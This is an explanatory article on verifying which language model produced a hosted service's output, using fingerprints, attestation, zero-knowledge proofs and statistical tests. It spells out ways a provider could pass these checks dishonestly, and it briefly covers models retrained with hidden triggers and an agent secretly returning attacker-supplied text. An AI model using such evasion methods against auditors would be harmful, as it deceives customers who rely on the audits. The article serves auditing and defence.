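| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without the limit on false alarms, the value for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens is 0.9993, and the paper's claim that 300 tokens are enough rests on this value. So a single 400-token letter would give the auditor good evidence of 4-bit weights. For the 8-bit cache, the auditor would have to pool about 25 letters, and the result would apply to the group without showing which letters were affected.

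The test missed the change in temperature because the honest runs came from two types of chip, and the differences between them hid the change. When the provider and the verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The two smaller models lost almost no accuracy on mixed hardware.

For Qwen3-30B, one honest set-up with different serving software produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, so the researchers left it out of their main baseline. In doing so, they had to judge which differences count as harmless. The hospital and its provider would have to make the same judgment in advance, or they could later argue over whether a failed test showed substitution or only different serving software.

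The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the claimed model. A provider running a 4-bit model can lower the temperature until that average looks right. In an experiment with this adjustment, the simpler test did about as well as guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

At temperature zero the noise term disappears, so a customer can test an open model without agreeing on seeds with the host. In November 2025 the researchers did this with five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably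 explains much of the difference. A large gap therefore shows that the configuration differs from the reference, but it doesn't show that the answers are worse. A dishonest host could also pass this test by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A verifier can get more information from each token if the provider also records some of the activations, the many intermediate values the model computes for every token before it computes the scores. These values differ slightly between two models even when both pick the same token.

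*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones. Storing each position and value directly would take 6 bytes, so the method stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 2 bytes per point. With two points, the polynomial is a straight line. If the values at positions 3 and 5 are 7 and 11, the line is y = 2x + 1, and the provider stores 2 and 1. The verifier runs the model, finds its own largest values at positions 3 and 5, and compares them with the 7 and 11 that the line gives. A different model might have its largest value at position 4, where the line gives 9, a number unrelated to that model's value.

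Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so a 400-token letter needs about 3.5 KB. The test fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in magnitude. Across different chips and software, honest runs never had more than 28 such differences, while a different model had at least 125. The method also detected hidden system prompts, even a short instruction to praise tacos, which produced at least 67 differences. That would help the hospital if its provider had quietly added a line to the prompt. Ong and colleagues warn that small prompt edits and slight retraining are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit and 16-bit calculations differ by only a small margin.

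Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix, which both sides generate from a shared seed. This might reduce 4,096 numbers to eight. The compression roughly preserves the distance between two lists, so the verifier can compare the short lists instead of the long ones. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. To detect the 8-bit cache as accurately as TOPLOC, it needed 25 to 75 percent less data.

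Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the approved model generated the text. Suppose the provider's servers were overloaded and a smaller model wrote the letter of October 14. The provider could run the finished letter through the approved model once, record genuine activations and pass the auditor's check. It could do the same with a letter that an employee had typed. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. *DiFR* argues that a cheating provider saves little, because it still has to run the approved model over the whole text. But by the paper's figures, running the model over existing text is three to five times faster than generating it, so a provider with a cheap enough small model might still save money.

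Token-DiFR closes this gap because the smaller model's words would often differ from those the approved model would choose with the same seed. A provider can combine the two methods, using the fingerprints to check the calculation and the seed to check the choice of words.

A provider can also use a small model honestly, through speculative decoding. The small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them, in a way that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The software uses its random numbers differently in this case, so the provider would have to record how it arrived at each token. The researchers outline a version of Token-DiFR for speculative decoding but have not tested it.

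### How repeatable hosted models are

These tests need access to the weights. Zhou examined the case where the verifier can only resend the request to a hosted model. The study tested nine models from seven providers at temperature zero, using 100 prompts of six types. Zhou describes ten repetitions of each prompt, which would make 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400, so the design must have varied somewhere. The analysis compared 15,120 pairs of answers.

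Zhou's main measure is the share of character positions at which two answers have the same character. Pairs of answers from the same model averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.617 for GPT-4.1, 0.392 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Pairs from different models averaged 0.114.

The measure exaggerates small differences. "Queens, New York" is longer than "New York City", so every later character in the two Feynman answers would be misaligned, even if the remaining words were the same. When scored by the share of words in common, answers from the same model averaged 0.710 and answers from different models averaged 0.321. Zhou also sent the requests through OpenRouter, an intermediary that can pass requests for an open model to different hosts, so some of the variation may come from the hosts rather than the models.

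The results on prose are discouraging for the hospital. Zhou found code much more repeatable than prose, and suggests that a re-run should match at least 98 percent of characters for code but only 10 percent for prose. Pairs of answers from different models scored 11.4 percent on average, so many substitutions would pass the 10 percent threshold. A stricter threshold would reject genuine re-runs of the less repeatable models.

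Re-running worked well in two of Zhou's other tests. In one, Zhou retrained three open models to contain hidden triggers, and ten prompts were enough to detect the altered models about 99 percent of the time. Zhou cautions that more careful attackers might evade detection more often. In the other, an agent had a valid certificate and listed the right model, but secretly returned text supplied by an attacker. The agent passed the certificate checks, and only the re-run exposed it.

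### One uncheckable agent in a chain

A step that the auditor can't re-run affects later steps in much the same way as a missing record. Suppose one agent extracts the diagnoses from a patient's file, a second writes a letter and a third translates it into Polish. The auditor can re-run the first and third agents' models exactly, but the second agent uses a hosted model whose answers vary too much to check.

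The auditor re-runs the translation and gets an exact match. This shows that the third agent faithfully translated the letter it received, but not that the letter came from the approved model. If someone had substituted another model at the second step and that model had invented a case of diabetes, the Polish letter would repeat the error and the re-run would still match.

Zhou states this as a theorem. If one agent in a chain is uncheckable, nobody can verify that any later agent's output comes from a legitimate chain of computation, even if each later agent passes its own test. The proof goes step by step along the chain. The next agent's input is unverified, so its output is a correct computation on unverified input, and the same holds for each agent after that. The later outputs may still be correct, and the auditor can still check each later step in isolation.

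Zhou therefore recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the others at the end, where no other agent depends on them. Where that isn't possible, Zhou suggests a checkpoint after the uncheckable agent, such as trusted hardware, a second execution or a human reviewer. A clinician who checks the letter against the patient's file can vouch for the diagnosis before the translation starts, but can't tell which model wrote the letter.

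### What a re-run requires

To re-run record 48,213, the auditor first needs the weights exactly as the server loaded them. If the provider served a 4-bit version but hands over the 16-bit original, a letter with an accurate record could fail the test. The provider also has to keep old weights for as long as patients may complain, including those of models it no longer offers.

The auditor also needs the full context, meaning every token the model read, and permission to see the patient's data in it. The auditor must use the stored tool results, because a new call to the medicines lookup might return a different entry and make a letter with a correct record fail the test.

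Someone other than the provider has to vouch for that context. Otherwise the provider could wait for a complaint, add "the patient has diabetes" to the stored request, and show that the approved model writes such a letter. The hospital's signature on its request, as in Zhou's ledger, prevents this tampering in the part the hospital sent. The hospital can't vouch for text the provider adds on its own servers, such as the system prompt, so the provider has to commit to that text before anyone complains.

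At temperatures above zero, Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the exact procedure that turns the seed into noise. For open-source serving software, the procedure is public and only a few dozen lines long. A provider with its own procedure would have to share it or offer a standard one. The auditor should also know the provider's chip type and software versions, since the test is most sensitive when the auditor uses the same ones.

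Computing cost is a smaller obstacle. *DiFR* puts the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so re-running all 40 million tokens of the hospital's monthly letters might cost a few hundred dollars, plus the cost of processing the prompts. The auditor can also re-run only a random sample, since a systematic fault affects many letters.

The weights are the hardest item to get. If the model is open, anyone with suitable hardware can re-run it, and the hospital doesn't have to trust the provider's account of what ran. If the model is closed, only the provider or an auditor it admits under a confidentiality agreement can do so. The provider can still benefit from re-running its own traffic, since Token-DiFR is designed to catch sampling faults like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025. But a hospital that receives only the provider's report of a successful re-run still has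 to trust the provider.

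## Can the link be proved without showing the weights?

A provider that keeps its weights secret can still give the hospital evidence of what ran. The provider can use a machine that signs a statement about the software and weights loaded on it, or compute a mathematical proof that weights fixed in advance produced the letter. Either way, the hospital needs only a hash of the weights or a commitment to them.

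### How a chip measures software

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that many business computers contain. It holds private keys that never leave the chip, and registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. When the computer starts, its first program hashes the second one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The second program does the same for the third, and so on. The chip mixes each new hash into a register:

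r(n) = H( r(n − 1) + H(program n) ).

Suppose the programs are a boot loader, an operating system and the model server, and an intruder has altered the operating system. The boot loader sends the altered system's hash to the chip before that system starts, so the intruder's code runs too late to block the hash. The altered system can send a false hash for the model server, but it can't remove its own, so the register holds a value that the approved software would not have produced.

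To get an attestation of the machine, the verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register values. The verifier compares the register values with the reference values that approved software produces, and checks that the chip's maker has certified the chip.

A TPM holds evidence of what the machine loaded, but it doesn't protect the memory afterwards. A protected processor, also called a trusted execution environment, isolates the running program, usually by encrypting its memory, so that even the provider's administrators can't read or change it. This would help with the gap Kliukovkin acknowledged, in which another program alters the weights after the server has checked them. A protected processor can also keep weights secret on someone else's machine, because the developer can encrypt them and release the key only to a processor whose attestation matches.

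### An inference certificate and its five checks

Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose attestations for individual outputs. They want organizations, including regional hospital systems, to run models on their own workstations instead of in distant data centers. A hospital that did this would also write its own logs, so an outside auditor would need evidence that the hospital could not have altered.

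For each response, the workstation's software assembles a record of the time, the hashes of the query and the response, the hash of the weight manifest, the device's identifier, the quantization level in use and the version of the serving software. It passes this record to the TPM, which signs it together with the register values. The result is an inference certificate, which the software adds to a hash chain. An auditor verifies it in five steps:

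| Step | What the auditor checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip's certificates, up to the manufacturer's published root | The manufacturer vouches for the chip |
| 2 | The signature | The holder of the signing key signed this record |
| 3 | The register values, against those of approved software | The machine started approved software |
| 4 | The weight manifest's hash, against the one the model's developer published | The record names a published release |
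| 5 | The hash of the response | This text is the one in the record |

For the first two steps, the auditor also needs evidence that two keys belong to the same chip, because the manufacturer certifies one key in the chip and the chip signs with another. A registration procedure can supply this evidence. The auditor should also hash the request, which none of the five steps covers. Otherwise a dishonest hospital could present a genuine certificate for a letter with a false account of what the clinician had asked.

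The chip signs whatever record the software gives it and does not check which model ran, so the claim that these weights wrote this letter comes from the software. In the earlier example, overloaded servers passed the letter of October 14 to a smaller model while the logging software kept writing the usual manifest hash. If somebody had altered the logging software to do this, the register values would be wrong and step 3 would fail. But if the approved software had contained the fault from the start, all five steps would pass and the certificate would name the wrong model. Somebody therefore has to review the approved software before auditors rely on its hash.

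The quantization level is an important field in this design because the software lowers the precision of the weights from 16 bits to as few as 2 when the machine gets too hot. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Vinjam and Narukulla give indicative scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, of 80.5 percent at 16 bits and 74.1 percent at 2 bits. Two letters could have the same manifest hash even though the model that wrote one of them was noticeably worse.

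### Chip makers, firmware and reference values

An auditor who accepts such a certificate trusts the chip's maker to keep its root keys secret, certify only genuine chips and write sound firmware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds to this list resistance to side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that can reveal a secret. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in protected processors, and some of the attacks need physical access to the machine. The provider, which is the party under suspicion, has that access. If it extracted a signing key, it could sign any register values, and all five steps would pass.

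Hardware also limits which providers can offer this evidence. Song notes that attestation requires graphics chips with confidential-computing features and doesn't extend to Amazon's Trainium chips.

An auditor can learn little from a register value unless somebody has published the software that produces it. Step 3 of the certificate assumes a published system image. Google's Private AI Compute instead checks attestations against internal reference values, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Such a check can detect an intruder who alters Google's servers, but a customer would have to rely on Google, or on a reviewer that Google admits, to know which software the values represent. In the TPM scheme that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described in June 2025, a customer can check the signature without help, but still needs the reference values and some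 way to examine the software behind them.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Auditors want to check whether the version of a model that is running is the one outside evaluators tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants gave this check considerable attention and that it appears feasible with current methods. A cryptographic proof could make the check possible without a trusted chip.

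*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as methods that let a prover show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the proof itself. Here the provider is the prover, and the statement is roughly "I hold weights that match this commitment, and with this request they produce this letter."

It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation with less work than doing it. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this is possible for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, use it as a separate diagnostic. Suppose a provider claims that W × X = Y, where the matrices are:

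| | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Second row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 10 and 3. It takes 10 times the first row of Y plus 3 times the second, which gives 319 and 370. It combines the rows of W in the same way, gets 19 and 32, and multiplies this pair by X. The result is again 319 and 370, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 44 instead of 43, the first number from Y would have been 322. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing Y directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million.

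The verifier must pick the random numbers after the provider has fixed Y. A provider that knew them in advance could change 19 to 22 and 43 to 33. The errors of +3 and −10 would cancel, because 10 × 3 equals 3 × 10, and the wrong product would pass the check. If the provider sends the proof without any back-and-forth, the software derives the random numbers from a hash of everything the provider has committed to so far.

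Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have W, and Lim and Yong point out that an ordinary commitment doesn't let an auditor combine the rows of secret weights. Proof systems therefore use commitments that let the provider prove the result of a random combination without handing over the weights. A zero-knowledge system also uses random numbers to mask the values it discloses, so they reveal nothing about the weights.

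### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Anthropic researchers built it with colleagues from universities and companies including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a compact type of zero-knowledge proof that doesn't require the prover and verifier to exchange messages back and forth.

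*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a process in which the provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. After the model answers a request, the provider's software computes a proof for that request, normally in a batch with others. The customer then checks the proof against the commitment on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip or access to the weights.

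Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, and the prover's work depends on that smaller number. The prover ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip and loaded the weights a layer at a time from about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Razzaq and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, report these figures:

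| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to commit to the weights, once | 39 minutes |
| Commitment that the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | 17 tokens per second |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to verify a proof on 24 processor threads | 17 seconds |
| Time to verify a proof on one thread | 21 seconds |

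At these speeds, a full batch takes nearly four minutes and a single request about one minute, so a clinician would receive the letter before the proof. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that researchers had proved this model's output only once before, and that proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours.

Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary serving, so one hour of serving needs three to four days of proving on the same type of chip. This range comes from Pogorelec's comparison with the serving program vLLM, which ran an 8-bit version of the model on eight H100s. The ratio was about 72 across the test runs and about 94 at the heaviest load. A provider could more easily produce proofs for a few disputed letters than for every answer it gives.

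Claude, Anthropic's model, helped write FlashProve. To make the system easier to check, the researchers stated its main guarantees in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The guarantees are that an honest provider can produce a valid proof, that a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, and that the proof doesn't reveal the weights. FlashProve has a fast verifier in C++ and a slow reference verifier in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

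The hospital mainly needs to examine the verifier. A bug in the provider's proving software might reveal weights or make a proof of a true statement fail, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. The hospital no longer has to trust a chip maker, but it must trust the hash functions, the mathematics and whoever checked the verifier's code.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

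Razzaq describes the proof as showing that the committed model produced the response's tokens. Solberg (2026), who built a competing system and so has a reason to stress the differences, gives a narrower but specific account in *Sable*. In that account, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the token that the model scores highest after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored response against a looser standard.

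With the default setting, a 400-token letter would need 400 proofs, and the hospital's letters contain 40 million tokens a month. FlashProve's hidden commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, normally of 24 requests each, so one commitment covers only about 16 million requests. After that, the provider has to publish a new one. Commitments that hide their contents include random values, so a customer can't compare the old and new commitments to tell whether the weights are the same.

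With the optional setting, one proof could cover a whole letter. If each proof took no longer than in the published tests, a single H100 could prove all 100,000 letters in about 11 days. The proofs would fill almost 1.9 terabytes, and a 24-thread processor checking one proof per thread could verify them all in about a day. However, each letter and its input would have to fit within 1,024 tokens. A 400-token letter would leave only 624 for the system prompt, the tool definitions and the patient's record.

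Solberg also points out that FlashProve doesn't check the sampling step. The hospital's assistant runs at a temperature of 0.7, so many genuine letters contain words that were not the model's first choice, and the default setting can't prove those words. The looser setting can accept some of them, but it gives the provider some freedom to choose among likely words. FlashProve also accepts a response that has been cut short. If the provider's software dropped the last paragraph of a letter, which warned the patient not to drive, the proof for the rest would still verify.

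Anthropic presents the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda," as Constantin quotes it.

### Why these systems prove an integer version of the model

A proof of this kind establishes exact equations between whole numbers. But ordinary serving software uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary from run to run, as the repeated Feynman answers showed. Solberg therefore argues that the provider must first define a version of the model in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version of this kind that uses integers, and use tables for operations such as exponentials.

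Proof systems usually calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so a false equation can pass. With the prime 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 1 would pass because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Sable uses a prime of about 2.13 billion, which is small enough for fast arithmetic but not much larger than the sums inside a model. It therefore also proves limits on the size of the numbers, so that any equation that holds for the remainders also holds for the numbers themselves.

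The integer version is a different model from the original, though closely related. For FlashProve, Anthropic started from a third party's 4-bit release of Maverick. In tests on two sets of text, the integer model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. At the lower rate, a 400-token letter would contain about 27 such positions. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original at 13.7 percent of positions.

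These differences don't necessarily make the answers worse. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But in early tests by Lim and Yong, a small converted model produced nonsense because the software stored the values passed between its layers in only 12 bits. With about 24 bits, the integer model agreed with the original on roughly 85 percent of tokens.

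A provider can therefore serve the integer version and list it in the manifest, so that every letter comes from the model it can prove. Or it can serve the ordinary version and prove the integer one afterwards, but then it won't be able to prove some honest letters, because they will contain words that the integer version would not have chosen. Song adds that these failures can leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden calculations.

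The problem extends beyond research prototypes. noze reports that the startup Attestable, which announced $20 million in funding for such proofs, also quantizes its matrix multiplications to integers and limits requests to 16,000 tokens. Attestable calls both limits temporary.

### Sable: whole responses, open weights

Sable proves more about each response than FlashProve does. One proof covers every token, the stopping rule and, at temperatures above zero, the random choice of words. Because the proof covers the stopping rule, a letter with its last paragraph missing would fail. The seed for the random choice comes partly from a one-time number that the customer supplies, so the provider can't choose it.

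Solberg used a single graphics chip to prove Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds and on a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds. The shorter proof was 134.8 MiB and took 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. At that rate, proving the hospital's 100,000 letters would cost about $6,400 and produce about 14 terabytes of proofs a month.

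However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one discloses some values from the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a provider's secret weights. The hospital's letters would require that many proofs in six days. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

In return, the commitment is easier to interpret, because it is a plain Merkle root and a fixed program converts the published 16-bit weights into the integer version. Anyone can download the weights, convert them, recompute the root and confirm that a proof refers to that release. An auditor with suitable hardware could also re-run the model with the shared seed, probably for less money. But a patient's lawyer could check the proof years later on a laptop, without the weights and without deciding how much rounding error to accept.

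### Proving only part of the calculation

Both systems prove every step, which accounts for much of the computation they require. In Lim and Yong's method, the provider proves only a sample of the steps. The provider divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. The verifier chooses some chunks at random only after the provider has made this commitment. The provider then proves those chunks, along with the first and last, which connect the calculation to the request and the answer.

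For Llama-2-70B, the calculation had 163 chunks, and the researchers proved three random ones and the two at the ends. This took 21 minutes and produced a proof of 4.34 MiB, which took 46 seconds to verify. If b of the M other chunks are wrong and the verifier picks s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to pick s chunks out of M. With one wrong chunk among 161 and three picks, this is 3/161, or 1.9 percent. With eight wrong chunks and 20 picks it is about 66 percent. A single proof at the tested setting is therefore weak evidence about the whole calculation, although the verifier can later ask for more chunks under the same commitments.

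The random choice also has to be outside the provider's control. If the software derived it from the provider's own commitments, the provider could fabricate some chunks, see which ones the software picked, and start again if the sample included a fabricated one. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With a 66 percent chance of detection per attempt, the provider would need only about three attempts on average. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside party to register one set of commitments for each request and reveal a random number only afterwards.

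The prototype also doesn't hide the weights, and it relies on setup values that the researchers generated themselves for testing. Anyone who generates such values may learn a secret that lets them create false proofs, so a real service would need values from a joint procedure that no single party controls. FlashProve and Sable use hashes for their commitments and don't need this setup.

### FlashProve-Next and the error it tolerates

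Song's *FlashProve-Next*, which is independent of Anthropic's project despite its name, applies sampling to the ordinary floating-point model. While the server runs as usual, extra software records values from inside the calculation. The provider then commits to this record and proves randomly chosen blocks of it. For each block, the proof shows that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs, within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Because each block starts from recorded values, rounding differences can't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on almost four million blocks and rows of numbers from five models, no honest calculation failed.

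The commitment covers the number formats, the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule as well as the weights, so it comes closer to the hospital's manifest. If the provider quietly added a line to the system prompt, the proof would no longer match the commitment.

Because the check only samples the work, it tolerates some error. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. The default uses three groups of 105 samples. If half of the blocks in a group are wrong, one sample misses them with probability 1/2, and all 105 miss with probability 1/2^105. Song allows for a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2^64/2^105, or 1/2^41, which meets the target of 1/2^40.

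Stricter limits require more samples, and the cost of proving rises almost in proportion:

| Tolerated share of error | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50 percent | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30 percent | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20 percent | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10 percent | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default makes sense against a provider that wants to save money. If the router sends a request to a cheaper model, practically every block of the response is wrong, and sampling will detect the switch. But a patient's complaint may concern a single word. If somebody ran the approved model in full and then inserted "diabetes" into the letter, they would change one token in 400, far below even the strictest limit in the table. Song lists such small changes among those the system doesn't guarantee to catch. The system also doesn't check whether an outside tool's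 output is correct, so it would miss the metformin error.

*FlashProve-Next* is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. One of its main tests used Qwen3-0.6B, which has well under a hundredth of Maverick's parameters. The proof took 450 seconds even at a less strict setting with 153 samples.

### Proof relative to a commitment

The general form of the check, as Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set it out, is

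Verify(A, x, y, C, proof) = accept or reject,

where A is the published architecture of the model, x the request, y the output and C the commitment to the weights. The verifier accepts if some set of weights matches C and, in that architecture, turns x into y. Gong and colleagues call this guarantee "commitment-relative", because it ties the output to the committed weights and to no outside standard. They also found that a valid proof doesn't show how large a model did the work.

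The formula does not include the name "version 4.2", so the provider could train a cheap model, commit to it and tell the hospital that the commitment stands for version 4.2, and every proof would still be valid. As Lim and Yong put it, a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", and somebody other than the provider has to connect the name to the weights.

For an open model, anyone can check that the commitment and the file hash come from the same weights if they can recompute the commitment, as they can with Sable's. For a closed model, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could inspect the weights and confirm that they match both the commitment and the hash 9c41…07e8 in the manifest. The hospital needs this confirmation because nobody can compare the two values directly. A FlashProve commitment is a different kind of value from a file hash, and it covers an integer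 version of the weights.

An evaluator can show that it tested the same weights a customer is using, without seeing those weights. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the assistant for false diagnoses in September and requires a proof with every answer. If the proofs for the hospital's October letters verify against the same commitment, the hospital is using the weights that the laboratory tested. The hospital then has a reason to rely on the test results, whatever the provider calls the model. It still has to check that the system prompt and other components were the same, unless the commitment covers them too.

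Everyone also has to check proofs against the same commitment. A provider could give the laboratory a commitment to its best model and the hospital a commitment to a cheaper one, and both would find that their proofs verify. Before the first letter goes out, the provider should therefore enter each commitment in the manifest and publish it in a witnessed log, where the laboratory and the hospital can compare what they received.

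## What can an outsider test without records or weights?

The checks described so far need something from the provider, such as records, weights, a chip's signature or a proof. A customer with an ordinary account can still send requests and study the answers. If the hospital's provider claims to serve version 4.2, the auditor can compare the service's answers with a trusted sample of version 4.2's answers.

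One model can answer the same question in many ways, so the auditor has to compare distributions of answers. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the service gives each possible answer with the same probability as the claimed model. The auditor chooses the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an honest service fails, and usually sets it at 5 percent. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference, and because the test can miss one, a pass doesn't prove that the service matches the claimed model.

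### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one sample of answers from the claimed model and another from the service. They then compute

distance = (average similarity within the first sample) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

Suppose the auditor asks how often to take a tablet. The claimed model answers "once" 70 percent of the time and "twice" 30 percent, while the service gives each answer half the time. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The average score is 0.58 for two answers from the claimed model, 0.50 for two from the service, and 0.50 for one from each. The distance is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if the distributions were the same.

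Long answers are rarely identical, so the test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. To check whether chance could explain the distance between the two samples, the software can shuffle answers between them many times and recompute the distance each time. The service fails if the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked models. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

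In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that each served one of four Llama models. For less than $1 per audit, they flagged 11 endpoints whose outputs differed from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test can't distinguish quantization from a watermark or a sampling fault. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

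This test needs samples but not weights. For a closed model, the auditor can get the first sample from the developer's own API, or from the same service at an earlier date.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test does need a local copy of the weights. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts to the service once and generate 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the model. They score each answer by the average position of its tokens in the model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.37.

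If the service runs the claimed model, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a substitute tends to produce words to which the claimed model assigns low probability, too many ranks fall near 1. The prompts come from real conversations and none repeats, so a provider can't easily recognize the audit. Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, and a dishonest provider could notice the repetition.

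Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a substitution, over every share of substituted answers from none to all. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.39 with their test and 0.21 with Model Equality Testing. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests averaged between 0.04 and 0.09, while false alarms alone would give about 0.05.

On a live Mistral service from Hugging Face, Model Equality Testing reported a difference in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 21 percent of trials, close to the rank-based test's 19 percent.

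*DiFR* points out that both tests check only whether the answers fit the model's distribution, whereas Token-DiFR uses a shared seed to check the choice of each token.

### Why a small share of substituted answers is hard to detect

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several audit methods, mostly on whether they could distinguish a model from its 8-bit version:

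| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each model's style | About 50 percent correct, the same as guessing, though earlier work reached 98 percent between different models |
| Asking the model what it is | Often the right family, but the right size or precision less than 5 percent of the time |
| Model Equality Testing | Some power for larger models, below 20 percent for smaller ones |
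| Benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU and its 8-bit version 77.8 |
| Exact comparison at temperature zero | No exact match between hosted services and a local copy in 100 requests |
| Token probabilities | The strongest signal, but it varies with chips and software, and several providers don't return it |

Asking a model for its name is also an easy test to defeat, because a provider can use a system prompt to make another model answer "Llama". A provider can defeat benchmarks by recognizing well-known questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

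A provider can also substitute only some of the answers, chosen at random. If q is the share of substituted answers, the customer sees

P(mixed) = (1 − q) × P(claimed) + q × P(substitute).

When a provider substitutes a fraction q of its answers, every difference in probability is multiplied by q. The distance in Model Equality Testing is multiplied by q² because it depends on squared differences. In the tablet example, a provider that substitutes 20 percent of its answers will answer "once" 66 percent of the time. The distance falls from 0.08 to 0.0032, while the random variation between samples stays about the same. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20 percent of answers from an 8-bit model into those of a large Llama model, the test's power fell to about 5 percent, which is also the rate at which it would falsely flag an honest provider.

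### Audits of resellers

Substitutions by resellers are often much cruder. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the audit of "shadow APIs" that Guan cites, tested eight models at each of three services. It used LLMmap, a program that sends a few crafted questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

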